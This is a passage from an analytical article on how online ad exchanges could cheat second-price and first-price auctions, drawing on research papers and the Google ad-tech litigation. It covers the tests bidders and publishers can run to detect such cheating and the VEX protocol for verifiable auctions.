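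This result depends on the floor. With no floor and a last rival who quits at $4, pushing the price up to $6 would raise expected revenue to $4.50. Akbarpour and Li argue more generally that bidders in an ascending auction should stay in until the price reaches their true value, under any safe deviation. An operator with a profitable safe deviation could therefore announce it and earn just as much, so the original rules would not have maximised revenue.

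A display exchange has too little time for repeated rounds of bidding, so in practice it has to choose between a second-price and a first-price auction.

### What can bidders expose by pooling their records?

If the retailer and the hotel chain are the only bidders and compare records, they find that neither bid $9. If the publisher also confirms that its floor was $4, the three have shown that the operator broke the rules.

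With ten bidders, all ten may have to compare records, because any one left out could have bid the $9. Grigoryan and Möller (2023), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, measure how many participants must combine their information to detect any possible deviation. A second-price auction can require every bidder, while a first-price auction never requires more than two. In a first-price auction, a winner can detect an overcharge alone, and a higher bidder whom the operator passed over needs only the winner's record to detect it.

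Even complete pooling has gaps, as the table shows for second-price auctions.

| Deviation | If all bidders compare records | If the publisher joins them |
|---|---|---|
| The operator invents a bid that appears in no bidder's records | They find no matching bid, but the price could be the floor | Exposed |
| The operator secretly raises the floor | They find no matching bid, but the price could be the publisher's floor | Exposed if the rules allow only the publisher's floor |
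| The operator's own buying tool enters a false bid | Not exposed, because the tool's records include the bid | Not exposed |
| The operator takes more than its announced fee | Not exposed | Exposed if the fee is the same on every sale |

The states allege that Google set secret floors through Reserve Price Optimization. Bidders cannot tell a secret floor from an invented bid. The publisher can confirm that its own floor did not set the price. But if the published rules also let the operator "optimise" floors, the pooled records are evidence only that some floor set the price, and the operator can say that the rules permitted it.

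False bids from the operator's own buying tool are even harder to detect. The tool's records show a $9 bid, so the other bidders would need evidence that no advertiser had authorised it. If an advertiser had set a maximum of $12 and let the software choose each bid, even that advertiser couldn't tell whether $9 was an honest bid for this impression.

Bidders also have reasons to keep their records private. Competitors who see a bidder's bids can learn what it would pay, and Akbarpour and Li note that many procurement auctions forbid bidders from conferring, to prevent collusion.

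Hiding losing bids from the operator doesn't solve the problem either. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (2026) studies second-price auctions run as a series of private questions, with at least three bidders and three possible values. It proves that if the answers reveal nothing unnecessary about bids below the price, the operator has a safe deviation that never earns less than honesty and sometimes earns more. The first useful question must ask whether a bidder has the highest possible value, so a bidder who says yes reveals its maximum before the operator has settled the price.

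### Where does the protection of a first-price auction end?

In Akbarpour and Li's model, an operator can't gain by cheating in a first-price auction. The most it can charge any bidder without being detected is that bidder's own bid, and the rules already require the highest bidder to pay its full bid. But the model describes one sale by an operator who cares only about revenue from that sale. An ad exchange may also own a buying tool, take a fee from the publisher and run another auction with the same bidders a moment later.

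An operator with its own buying tool may care who wins. Suppose the retailer bids $6.67, and the operator's tool would have bid $6 for a client without seeing the other bids. If the tool sees the retailer's bid first, it can bid $6.68 and win. The retailer sees only that it lost. If the tool would have bid $7.50, it can bid $6.68 instead, which costs the publisher 82 cents before fees. Last Look gave AdX a similar advantage.

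The first-price rule protects the winning bidder from an overcharge but does not protect the publisher. Akbarpour and Li describe a middleman who promises to pass on a seller's price and take a 10% commission, then quotes the buyer a higher price and keeps the difference. An exchange could cheat a publisher similarly, because the publisher sees its payout but not the winning bid.

Private floors create another opportunity to overcharge bidders. In *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) consider a seller who has a private cost of parting with the item, as a publisher does when it has another use for an ad space. In their example, two bidders each value the item at $1 or $2, with equal probability, and the seller's cost is either zero or 70 cents. A seller with no cost maximises profit by setting a floor of $1 and accepting bids of $1 or $1.67, while a seller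 with the 70-cent cost does so by setting a floor of $2.

Now suppose the seller has no cost, and the first bidder has bid $1.67. Following the rules would bring in $1.67, whatever the second bidder does. The seller can instead tell the second bidder that the floor is $2. Half the time it sells for $2, and otherwise it accepts the first bid, so it earns $1.83 on average. The second bidder can't object, because a seller with the higher cost would have quoted the same floor. Once bidders expect this trick, they bid less from the start and the seller ends up worse off. Announcing the floor publicly would restore the auction's credibility.

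False bidders can also raise bids in a first-price auction without winning. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (2025) points out that bidders bid closer to their true value when they face more competition. In the textbook case with evenly spread values, a retailer who values an impression at $10 bids $5 against one rival and $6.67 against two. If the operator invents the second rival and the retailer wins, the operator gains $1.67, and the retailer's bill still matches its bid.

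Sornwanee (2026), in *Very Credible Auction*, questions whether the bid really limits the price. An operator that knows the retailer bids two-thirds of its value can infer from a $6.67 bid that the retailer values the item at $10. It could then offer the item at $9.99, and the retailer would gain a cent by accepting. Reopening the sale of a single impression would be impractical, but the operator could use the same inference to set the retailer's price floor for the next one.

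### A laboratory test

*Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (Dianat and Freer, 2023) tested how far people exploit a second-price auction when they can, with 285 participants at the University of East Anglia. Each auction had two buyers, with private values between 0 and 100 tokens, and one seller, who received the price. Participants kept their roles for ten rounds, but the experimenters anonymously reshuffled the groups each round so that sellers could not build a reputation.

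In two versions, the computer applied first-price or second-price rules. In the third, the instructions described a second-price auction, but the seller saw both bids and could choose the winner and any price up to the winner's bid. Buyers knew the seller could do this. In theory, sellers should always charge the winner's full bid, and buyers should respond by bidding half their value, as in a first-price auction.

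| | First-price | Second-price, rules enforced | Second-price, seller free to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 72 | 69 | 144 |
| Predicted bid, as a share of value | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Estimated bid, as a share of value | 74% | 101% | 83% |
| Predicted average price, in tokens | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Actual average price, in tokens | 50 | 36 | 53 |

Of the 48 sellers who could cheat, 23 overcharged in every round, 22 did so sometimes and three never did. On average, they took 60% of the gap between the two bids. Only six took all of it every time. Sellers were more likely to overcharge when the gap was larger.

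Dianat and Freer suspected that sellers disliked breaking rules. They ran another version of the experiment with 72 people, giving sellers the same powers but leaving the auction rules out of the instructions. The sellers' average share of the gap rose from 60% to 87%, and buyers' bids fell to 75% of their value. Only the instructions had changed, so the result supports their explanation.

An ad exchange may not show the same restraint. The laboratory sellers set each price themselves, while an exchange's engineers can write one rule that software applies to billions of sales. A company may fear lawsuits or a damaged reputation, but the experiment deliberately left out reputation.

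More worryingly, the buyers knew that the seller could cheat but did not lower their bids enough to cancel the seller's gain from cheating. The average price was therefore 17 tokens higher than when second-price rules were enforced. Some of the difference reflects a general tendency to overbid, since buyers also bid too much in the ordinary first-price auction. They also had no other seller to buy from.

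### How should a bidder respond in repeated auctions?

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Learning against Non-credible Auctions*, work out how a bidder should respond when an operator announces second-price auctions but may overcharge. Several of the researchers worked at the Chinese shopping platforms Taobao and Tmall. In their model, the winner pays

price = α × best rival bid + (1 − α) × own bid

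where α measures the operator's honesty. At α = 1 the auction is an honest second-price auction, and at α = 0 the winner pays its full bid. The false $9 bid corresponds to α = 0.2.

If G(b) is the probability that the best rival bid is below b, a bidder with value v should choose the bid that maximises

(v − b) × G(b) + α × (the area under G from zero to b)

When the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum above v, the optimal bid is v / (2 − α). A retailer with a value of $10 should bid $10 if the operator is honest, $6.67 if α is 0.5 and $5 if α is zero. The laboratory sellers took 60% of the gap on average, so by the same formula their buyers should have bid about 63% of their value instead of the 83% they did bid.

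The bidder still has to estimate α. Suppose it knows that the best rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $10, and it wins every auction by bidding $10. If the operator is honest, the bidder should pay $5 on average. If it pays $7 on average, α is 0.6. But without reliable information about its rivals, it could also explain the $7 by assuming that the operator is honest and the rivals bid more.

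Wang and colleagues measure the cost of this uncertainty as the profit a bidder loses compared with one who knew α and the rivals' bidding pattern from the start. If the bidder knows the pattern but not α, the loss grows very slowly under some assumptions about the distribution of rival bids. If it knows neither and sees only its own wins and bills, the loss grows roughly in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of auctions. At that rate, the loss is about 22 times as large when there are a hundred times as many auctions.

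Also learning the price after a lost auction can reduce that to about 10 times the loss, provided α is not close to zero. Reports on the price needed to win, which Google promised buyers in 2019, could therefore be valuable. But they come from the operator, which may distort them too. The model accounts for such distortion only by assuming that the same α governs the bills and the reports.

It also assumes that α never changes. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a bidder could still learn if the operator varied its pricing over time. An operator that sets price floors based on past bids, as the states allege Google did, would be even harder to bid against.

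## What tests can bidders and publishers run from outside?

A bidder can seldom tell from its bills alone whether it faces a dishonest operator or aggressive rivals. It can learn more by randomly varying its bids and watching how the price changes. Google tested rival exchanges this way with DV360, its buying tool for large advertisers.

### Project Poirot

Google (2024) told the Virginia court in its proposed findings of fact that some exchanges announced second-price auctions but ran something closer to first-price auctions. Advertisers who bid their full value in those auctions overpaid. More than half of DV360's bidding went through other companies' exchanges, and Google could not always tell which kind of auction they were running.

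Google launched Project Poirot in 2017 to test whether exchanges were running true second-price auctions. Every day, DV360, Google's ad-buying tool, experimented with a small share of each advertiser's bids to find the best strategy for each exchange. If a bid is cut from $10 to $8 and still wins, the advertiser saves $2 in a first-price auction but nothing in a true second-price auction. DV360 lowered its bids on exchanges where doing so left advertisers better off.

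OpenX (2025), a rival exchange suing Google for damages, alleges that Google's DV360 systematically reduced its bids on any exchange that deviated from second-price behaviour by more than a fixed threshold. It says the first version of this mechanism cut bids by up to 40%, and a second version, launched in late 2018, by up to 90%.

| What changed | By how much | Standing of the figure |
|---|---|---|
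| DV360 spending on exchanges other than AdX, first version | Down about 10% | Google's internal finding, as OpenX reports it |
| DV360 spending on OpenX, first version | Down 30% | Google's internal finding, as OpenX reports it |
| Spending on AdX by advertisers using DV360 | Up 9% on average | Found by the Virginia court |
| Spending on exchanges that failed the test | Down about 10% | Exhibit cited by Google |
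| Spending on exchanges that passed | Up 6% | Exhibit cited by Google |
| Advertisers' gain (value minus price) | Up 6%, or $252 million | Exhibit cited by Google |
| DV360 spending on OpenX by December 2018, against a year earlier | Down 40% | Alleged by OpenX |

OpenX calls Poirot a weapon against header bidding. Header bidding gave exchanges good reason to give up second-price auctions. In an example from OpenX's complaint, one exchange has bids of $1.00 and $0.50, and another has bids of $2.00 and $0.40. Under second-price rules they submit $0.51 and $0.41 to header bidding, so the advertiser bidding $2.00 loses. Almost every major exchange therefore moved to first-price auctions, so a test for first-price behaviour picked out the exchanges that used header bidding. OpenX says internal documents show that Google wanted to "dry out" header bidding and had first considered not bidding in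 it at all.

Google replies that the test did not depend on whether an exchange took part in header bidding, that advertisers could opt out, and that two large exchanges, AppNexus and Index Exchange, received 23.7% and 33.3% more DV360 spending after Poirot launched. Those increases don't show that Poirot helped the exchanges, since spending may have been growing anyway. But the government's own expert, R. Ravi, agreed in his deposition that bid shading was "necessary" in auctions that were not second-price. OpenX also says it announced its move to first-price auctions in late 2017, after months of preparation with DV360 and other buying tools. Any sensible bidder would then have shaded its bids on OpenX, whatever its view of header bidding.

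Judge Brinkema did not count Poirot among Google's unlawful practices. It is harder for Google to explain why AdX kept passing Poirot's test. OpenX alleges that Google's staff found that a new version of Reserve Price Optimization (RPO) would trigger Poirot, and adjusted it until it didn't. It also alleges that AdX did not apply dynamic revenue share (DRS) to bids from DV360. If both claims are true, DV360 was running a test whose threshold only AdX, among the exchanges, had been told. Any exchange with that information could have designed its floors to stay just below the threshold.

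OpenX, on the other side of the experiment, saw DV360's spending fall and ran its own tests for months without finding the cause. OpenX says that when it asked, Google blamed European privacy law and an unrelated technical standard. An exchange can change its own auction and see whether a buyer returns, but it would have to guess which of hundreds of possible changes the buyer's software responds to.

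### Comparing prices with bids

Bidders with far less data than Google ran tests too. Wilson (2018), in *Questioning Second-Price Auctions in Ad Tech*, describes how AdRoll, a company that buys ads for its clients, checked four exchanges. It used only auctions that the exchange had labelled second-price, and its first test needed nothing but its own records:

ratio = price paid ÷ own bid

On exchange A, AdRoll regularly won impressions for a small fraction of its bid, as expected in a second-price auction. On exchange B, it usually paid exactly what it had bid. On exchange C, it often paid either its full bid or about 90% of it. On exchange D, the prices it paid did not cluster at either level, but they were almost never a small fraction of its bid.

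Wilson asks how a rival's bid could so often equal a fixed share of AdRoll's own. A floor based on AdRoll's past bids would produce that pattern, but so would a rule charging 90% of the current bid. Wilson does not name the exchanges, and the auctions on exchange C were private deals.

AdRoll's second test compared its actual gain with the gain it should have made. With G(b) again the probability that the best rival bid is below b, an honest second-price auction gives a bidder with value v an expected gain of

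the area under G from zero to v

For example, if the best rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $10, a bidder who values impressions at $10 should gain $5 CPM on average. AdRoll's actual gain was fairly close to its prediction on exchange A but much smaller than predicted on the other three exchanges.

An honest exchange can fail either test. Header bidding may raise the floors on one exchange and not on another, and bidders may compete harder on that exchange than AdRoll's model assumed. Wilson acknowledges these explanations and adds that AdRoll might have misunderstood what some exchanges were telling it. AdRoll could protect its clients without settling whether an exchange was honest. It estimated the probability of paying close to its own bid and shaded its bids more as that probability rose. In its A/B tests, this earned more for clients than trusting the exchange's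 label.

### Changing bids at random

AdRoll bid more for impressions that it valued more, and its rivals probably valued many of the same impressions. Prices could therefore rise with its bids even in an honest auction. Random changes to the bids remove this problem because they are unrelated to an impression's value.

Comparing the average price paid at two bid levels doesn't reliably reveal manipulation, because a higher bid can raise the average even in an honest second-price auction. Suppose the best rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $10. A bidder who enters $8 wins 80% of the time and pays $4.00 on average when it wins. If it enters $8.80 instead, it pays $4.40 on average. The average rises by 10% because the higher bid also wins some more expensive impressions.

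Deng and Lahaie (2019), in *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, get around this with a test that uses both win rates and payments. *Incentive-compatible* is the usual technical term for a truthful auction. The bidder multiplies each of its usual bids by 1 − s, 1 or 1 + s, chosen at random, and records whether it won and what it paid. For each of the three groups it then calculates

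g = average over all auctions of (bid − price if it won, or zero if it lost)

If the auction is incentive-compatible, the results must satisfy

(g at usual bid − g at lower bid) ÷ s ≤ usual bid × win rate ≤ (g at higher bid − g at usual bid) ÷ s

To see why, suppose the bidder raises its bid from $8 to $8.80. In every auction it would have won at $8, the price stays the same, so the difference between bid and price grows by the full 80 cents. If the operator raises the price along with the bid, the difference grows by less and the upper limit drops. The table uses the same rival bids, a usual bid of $8 and changes of 10%.

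| Auction | Lower limit | Usual bid × win rate | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest second-price | $6.08 | $6.40 | $6.72 | Passes |
| Price halfway between own bid and best rival bid | $3.04 | $6.40 | $3.36 | Fails |
| First-price | $0 | $6.40 | $0 | Fails |

Deng and Lahaie tried the test on bids from more than 20 million real auctions on Google's exchange, all involving one large advertiser. They simulated the auction rules, each day moving the price further from the second-highest bid toward the winner's own. With bid changes of 5% or 9%, the test detected an overcharge of only one-fifth of the gap between those two bids. With changes of 1%, it missed that overcharge but detected every larger one. It raised no false alarm when the winner paid the second-highest bid.

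Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility*, reduce the same comparison to one number:

index = (g at higher bid − g at lower bid) ÷ (2s × usual bid × win rate)

The index is 1 for an honest second-price auction, 0 for a first-price auction, and 0.5 in the halfway case above. A bidder can follow the index over time or use it to compare exchanges, but can't tell from it how far to shade a bid.

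That depends on the money at stake. Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka (2019), in *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions*, estimate how much a bidder loses by being truthful:

loss from truthful bidding = (expected gain from the best possible bid) − (expected gain from bidding the true value)

A bidder who values impressions at $10 and faces the same rivals loses nothing by bidding truthfully in an honest second-price auction. In a first-price auction, it would gain $2.50 on average by bidding $5 but nothing by bidding $10, so its average loss from bidding truthfully is $2.50. In the halfway case, the best bid is $6.67 and the average loss is 83 cents.

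Testing every possible bid would waste money on bad ones. Feng and colleagues' method divides the day's auctions into blocks, then bids the true value in one block and a different test bid in each of the others. Each day it chooses the test bids that have done best so far, giving extra weight to bids it has tried too few times to judge. The method's error falls as the bidder enters more auctions and rises with the number of possible bids. In simulations, the method did better than choosing bids at random.

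### What can go wrong with a bid experiment?

All three methods test whether truthful bidding is a bidder's best strategy, not whether the operator follows its rules. Google's search auction and an openly declared first-price auction would both fail, even if run exactly as announced, because bidders in both can gain by bidding less than their true value. A failed test is therefore evidence that the operator broke its rules only if it promised a second-price auction.

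The market may also change during the test. Feng and colleagues assume that every auction comes from the same underlying pattern, an assumption that fails if the operator changes its rules halfway through. Google, relying on its expert Paul Milgrom, argued in Virginia that small firms can get enough data by experimenting with more of their bids or for longer. That argument is sound in a stable market, but a longer test gives the operator more time to change something.

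The groups in an experiment can also affect one another. If the higher bids use up a campaign's daily budget, the ordinary bids may stop early and appear to do worse. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) reports that simple A/B tests of second-price ad markets were biased, whether the experimenter divided users or advertisers, and that the direction of the bias could not be predicted. The same problem applies to Google's internal tests of its programmes, including one in which Project Bernanke raised publishers' revenue by 8.0%.

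An operator that cheats rarely is hard to catch by any such method. Milionis and Pires (2026), in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, consider a tester who can set every bidder's bid and see the result, without seeing the code. They work out how many trials it takes to tell a truthful auction from one that would need corrections in at least a share ε of all bid combinations. With n bidders, the number grows roughly in proportion to

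n ÷ ε

Catching violations that are one-tenth as common takes ten times as many trials. If only one combination of bids produces a violation, the number of trials needed to find it can double with each additional bidder. Even if each bidder has only two possible bids, 30 bidders have more than a billion combinations.

A real advertiser is in a worse position, since it controls only its own bids. ε also counts combinations instead of money, so an operator could profit by cheating only on the few worth the most. An auditor with a test copy of the auction could choose all the bids, but would need assurance that the copy matched the live system.

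### Finding floors that depend on past bids

A floor set before the auction starts passes the same-day test, because changing today's bid does not change today's price. The states allege that RPO worked this way. To detect such a floor, a bidder has to change its bids now and look for an effect on later prices.

Google researchers published methods for doing this while, according to the states, RPO was running. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (Lahaie et al., 2018) warns against two natural designs, one of which is to add a fixed amount to every bid. Suppose a seller sets a floor for a single bidder who bids $1 on 60% of impressions and $3 on the rest. A $3 floor earns an average of $1.20 per impression and a $1 floor earns $1.00, so the seller chooses $3. If the bidder adds $1 to every bid, a $4 floor earns $1.60 and a $2 floor earns $2.00, so the seller chooses $2.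 Because the floor fell when the bids rose, the bidder might wrongly take this as proof that its bids aren't being used against it. Multiplying every bid by the same factor avoids this problem, because the seller's best floor rises by that factor too.

The other flawed design raises and lowers bids at random from one impression to the next. If the seller sets one floor for all mobile readers of a newspaper, it learns from the high and low bids together and applies the same floor to both. The bidder then sees no difference in floors between the two, however much its past bids affect them. To detect the effect, the bidder has to raise its bids for some whole groups of impressions and lower them for others, with groups at least as broad as those the seller uses to set floors.

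Deng and Lahaie's second test follows this advice. On the first day, the bidder gives each group its own random multiplier, between 0.8 and 1.2 for example. It then returns to its usual bids and calculates, for a later day,

history score = average over groups of (multiplier − 1) × later gain per auction

Suppose a bidder raises its bids by 20% for one group and lowers them by 20% for another, otherwise similar group. A few days later, the bidder gains $2 CPM on the first and $3 on the second. The score is (0.2 × 2 − 0.2 × 3) ÷ 2, or −0.10. With many groups, a score clearly below zero means higher bids led to worse terms, which is what learned floors would cause. A score above zero suggests that the exchange had been sending fewer opportunities to low bidders.

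In the simulations, Google's exchange set price floors based on the first day's bids. Changing bids by 20% or 30% revealed these floors in every second-price auction and every mixture of second-price and first-price rules. On the day of the experiment, 30% changes reduced the advertiser's gain by more than 7%, and 20% changes reduced it by just over 3%.

The test failed in a pure first-price auction. A truthful bidder gains nothing with or without a floor, so the score is always zero. A bidder who shades, bidding below its value, does have a gain that floors can reduce. It could adapt the test, but would have to separate the effect of the floors from changes in its own shading. AdX has used first-price auctions since 2019.

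An operator can also spread the effect over time. In another simulation, the exchange used the bidder's results from several earlier days. Changes of 20% were enough to detect a two-day history, but detecting a four-day history required changes of 40% because each day's experiment had less influence. Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues add in *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* that a bidder is less likely to detect learned floors when the seller constrains them for other business reasons.

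In *Revenue-Incentive Tradeoffs in Dynamic Reserve Pricing*, Deng, Lahaie and colleagues approach the problem from the seller's side. They use past bids to set price floors that raise revenue while limiting bidders' incentive to bid below their true value. These floors are better for bidders than aggressive ones, but they are also harder for bidders to detect because they react less to past bids.

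### New accounts and reported prices

A simpler way to look for learned floors is to open a second account. The bidder assigns each impression at random to its new or its old account, enters the same bid from either and compares

price gap = average price on the old account − average price on the new account

If RPO worked as alleged, an old account that regularly bids $10 might pay $9 where a new one pays $4. The bidder also needs to track win rates, since a high floor may block some sales. Only one account should bid for each impression, because if both did, one account's bid could set the price the other pays.

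The advantage may not last, because the exchange starts learning about the new account straight away. It may also recognise the advertiser from its ads or website, or give every new account a floor based on similar buyers. A gap can have innocent causes, such as extra checks on new advertisers. The test is based on the states' allegations about RPO, so it would miss floors that an exchange ties to something other than the account.

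In today's first-price auctions, bidders have another number to test. Google says it tells every participant the lowest bid that would have won. If those reports are accurate, then for any randomly chosen bid b,

win rate at b = share of auctions in which the reported winning price was b or less

An operator that overstated the price after a bidder lost, to draw out higher bids, would fail this test because low bids would win more often than its reports implied. Figures Google gave the Virginia court suggest that some buyers predict prices well. In 2023, Criteo won 37% of its impressions on Google's platform by less than one cent CPM, compared with about 6% for DV360.

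### Experiments with floors

Publishers can run experiments of their own by choosing floors at random and comparing

revenue per impression offered = share of impressions sold × average payout

In the earlier Bernanke example, raising the floor to $7.90 would have cut the publisher's total for the two impressions from $14 to $7.90, or to $8 without Bernanke. The experiment identifies the better floor in either case, but the publisher can learn almost nothing from the ten-cent difference about whether Google dropped a bid.

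A publisher could learn more by offering the same impression several times, at $10, then $8, then $6, until somebody buys it. Google calls this multi-calling and considers it a trick for extracting higher bids from advertisers, who may think they are seeing several impressions. It told the court that it launched Project Bell in 2015 to lower Google Ads' bids on impressions from publishers that did this. The states allege that Bell punished publishers for not favouring AdX, but Google says it never launched a version that affected publishers who called other exchanges first. On either account, an operator with its own buying tool can lower its bids to publishers that run some kinds of experiment.

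### Matching payments to receipts

A publisher and a buyer who compare records don't need to experiment at all. For each impression they calculate

fee = 1 − (publisher's receipt ÷ buyer's payment)

Only impression-by-impression matching would have exposed DRS. In the earlier example, the fee was 15% on one impression and 25% on the next. Google told the court that publishers still received their agreed share, usually 80%, over each billing period, so totals for the period would not have shown the variation.

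It would not have taken many matches. If the operator changes its fee on a share q of sales, the chance that m randomly chosen matches include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)^m

If 5% of sales break a rule, checking 59 matched sales gives a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If 1% do, it takes 299. One reliable record of a 25% fee disproves a promise to charge 20% on every sale, but not a promise to charge 20% on average.

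Reliably matching a bidder's records with a publisher's is harder. Both parties need log-level data with a shared identifier, and their intermediaries must let them compare it. The industry's standard messages can send an auction number and a price to the winning bidder's buying tool, but the publisher may have only a daily total. In 2020 the British advertisers' association ISBA and the accounting firm PwC published a study that tried to trace spending from 15 advertisers to 12 publishers. They could match only 31 million of 267 million impressions (12%) from end to end, and could not account for 15% of what the advertisers had spent.

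A low match rate is a problem even with millions of records, because the matched impressions may not be typical. If the exchanges that keep good records also charge honest fees, the sample will make the whole market look more honest than it is.

Matching should in principle expose Bernanke too. In the earlier example, Google Ads charged one client $1 more than it paid the exchange, but on another impression it charged $1 less than it paid, which an ordinary fee cannot explain. However, OpenX notes that Google Ads charges advertisers for clicks while bidding for impressions. If a click costs $5 and one reader in 500 clicks, the advertiser pays an average of $10 per thousand impressions, but it pays nothing for 499 of every 500 impressions and $5 for the other. The parties would therefore have to compare averages over large groups. Even 100,000 impressions would produce about 200 clicks, give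 or take 14, so the amount the advertiser pays would vary randomly by about 7%.

### How long does it take to notice a 5% price rise?

An advertiser with no access to anyone else's records can still watch its own prices for a sudden change. Suppose the operator raises prices by 5%, while the advertiser's average daily price normally varies by 20% (one standard deviation). The advertiser compares the days before a known date with the same number of days after it. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of days it needs in each period is

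days = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (daily noise ÷ price change)²

The two constants come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen risks. With noise of 20% and a change of 5%, the test needs about 251 days of data before the change and 251 after, or 16 months in all, during which the operator may have made several more changes.

Smaller effects are far harder to verify. Google says the second version of DRS raised publishers' revenue by 2.80%, and that publishers could choose a fixed fee instead. A publisher with equally noisy revenue could have checked for that increase by switching between the two, but would have needed about 800 days of each.

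Pooling data helps a great deal if each advertiser's noise is independent. With 100 advertisers, the 251 days fall to about 3. But holidays, news and the end of the financial quarter affect many advertisers at once, and averaging does not remove them. If a share c of the noise (measured as variance) is common to everyone, then with N advertisers

days needed = 251 × (c + (1 − c) ÷ N)

| Share of noise common to all advertisers | Days before and after, with 100 advertisers |
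|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 25% | 65 |
| 50% | 127 |

If a quarter of the noise is common to all the advertisers, adding more advertisers cannot bring the figure below 63 days. The advertisers could remove some of this common noise by subtracting price changes on another exchange over the same days. That works only if the operator's change does not also affect the other exchange, for example by sending it more buyers.

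The calculation assumes that the advertiser knows when to look. If it doesn't, it can use *change-point detection*, which searches a series for the moment when its average shifts. One common method keeps a running score:

today's score = the larger of zero and (yesterday's score + today's price deviation − 2.5)

The deviation is the percentage by which today's price exceeds its normal level, and 2.5 is half the 5% rise that the advertiser wants to detect. Ordinary noise moves the score up and down, but a lasting 5% rise adds an average of 2.5 points a day. If the advertiser sets the alarm at about 263 points, it can expect one false alarm every 1,000 days and will detect the rise after about 83 days on average. This looks better than 251 days partly because the method assumes the normal price is known and looks only for increases.

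The same method works for win rates, payouts and an exchange's income from one buyer. It shows when a change happened but not why, as OpenX found when DV360's spending fell. An operator can also avoid a sudden shift by phasing in its changes, which OpenX says is why Google introduced Poirot gradually. If the advertiser keeps updating the price it treats as normal, a slow enough rise will never trigger an alert.

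### The tests applied to Google's programmes

Only the entries marked "simulated" come from published trials, in which Deng and Lahaie applied invented auction rules to real bids. The rest are inferences from how Google or its opponents say the programmes worked.

| Test | Dynamic revenue share | Project Bernanke | Learned floors (RPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of price to bid | Inference: some prices equal the bid, but ordinary floors can cause that too | Inference: looks normal when Google Ads drops a bid | Inference: prices may cluster at a steady share of the bid |
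| Random bids, same-day results | Inference: could catch the first version if the price followed the bid; the "truthful" version should pass | Inference: rivals see nothing; a Google Ads client might see its price follow its bid in subsidised auctions | Simulated: misses them, because the floor is already set |
| Random bids by group, later results | Inference: misses it, unless Google used a buyer's past bids to predict the fee | Inference: unlikely to isolate it | Simulated: catches them in second-price auctions, misses them in pure first-price auctions |
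| New account against old | Inference: misses it, with the same exception | Inference: misses it if both accounts use Google Ads | Inference: catches them if the floor belongs to the account |
| Random floors set by the publisher | Inference: finds the best floor but not the fee | Inference: finds the best floor but not the dropped bid | Inference: finds the best publisher floor but not Google's |
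| Matching payments to receipts | Inference: catches it from a small number of reliable matches | Inference: catches it in large groups of impressions, because Google Ads bills by the click | Inference: misses them, because both sides record the same higher price |
| Change-point detection | Inference: may date a fall in a rival exchange's win rate | Inference: may date a fall in payouts to a badly affected publisher | Inference: may date a price rise but not explain it |

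## Can an auction prove that it followed its rules?

The tests described so far leave the checking to bidders and publishers. *Verifiable Auctions for Online Ad Exchanges* (Angel and Walfish, 2013) proposes a system called VEX that shifts much of this work to the exchange. The exchange keeps a record of each auction and can later use it to prove who should have won and at what price, without revealing the other bids.

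### Committing to a bid

VEX relies on a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking string of fixed length. Anyone can compute it forwards, but nobody can feasibly run it backwards. Before showing the exchange its bid, each bidder picks a random secret and sends

commitment = the secret, hashed (10,001 − bid in cents) times

VEX allows bids of up to $100, or 10,000 cents. In the original example, the retailer bids $10 and hashes its secret 9,001 times, the bank bids $8 (9,201 times) and the hotel chain bids $5 (9,501 times). The final hash is the bidder's commitment. The exchange can't work out the bid from it, and the bidder can't later claim to have bid a different amount.

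1. The publisher signs a description of the impression, and the exchange sends it to the bidders it has chosen.
2. Each bidder returns its commitment, with a hash of its ad.
3. The exchange bundles the commitments and the publisher signs the bundle, after which nobody can add or change a bid.
4. Each bidder checks that the signed bundle includes its commitment, then reveals its bid and secret to the exchange.
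5. The exchange checks them against the commitments and announces that the retailer has won at $8. The publisher signs the result.
6. Later, any party can ask the exchange to prove the result.

To prove that the hotel chain bid no more than $8, the exchange reveals the result of hashing the hotel chain's secret 301 times. The auditor hashes that result another 9,200 times and gets the hotel chain's commitment. For the bank, the exchange reveals the original secret, which has a recognisable pattern. The auditor hashes it 9,201 times and gets the bank's commitment, which proves that the bank bid exactly $8. The one remaining bid must be the winner's, so the auditor only checks that the winning ad matches it. The auditor learns the price and the number of bidders, but not that the retailer bid $10 or the hotel chain $5.

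An exchange that charged the retailer $9 would fail the audit, because no commitment matches $9. If the exchange told the publisher that the price was $5, it would have to prove that the bank bid no more than $5, which it couldn't do.

Angel and Walfish acknowledge two ways around the audit. An exchange can plant a false bidder, but it must commit to the false bid before seeing the others. If it knows from past auctions that the retailer usually bids about $10, it might set the false bid at $9. The exchange can also conspire with the hotel chain and declare the chain the winner at $10. The retailer's bid then equals the price, the bank's is lower, and the winner's bid needs no proof. In effect, the hotel chain has a right of first refusal at the highest price anyone else offered.

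### Delay and cost

In tests with 20 bidders and light traffic, two faster versions of VEX finished within 120 ms, the standard time limit for bids on an exchange. They took 51 and 55 ms longer than an ordinary auction, and about 40 ms of each delay came from the extra round of messages.

The quicker version cut the number of auctions that one processor core at the exchange could handle from 12,000 to 6,000 a second. Proving one result took as much computing as running about 160 auctions, so an exchange with a third more computing power could prove the result of one auction in 480. At a billion auctions a day, it could audit about two million. Auditing about 30,000 randomly chosen auctions would give a 95% chance of catching a violation that affects one auction in 10,000.

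However, if a bidder never reveals its bid, the auction can't be audited. The quicker version saves time by checking for unrevealed bids only when somebody asks for an audit, so a dishonest exchange could more easily prevent an audit of an auction it wanted to hide by having a cooperative bidder not reveal its bid.

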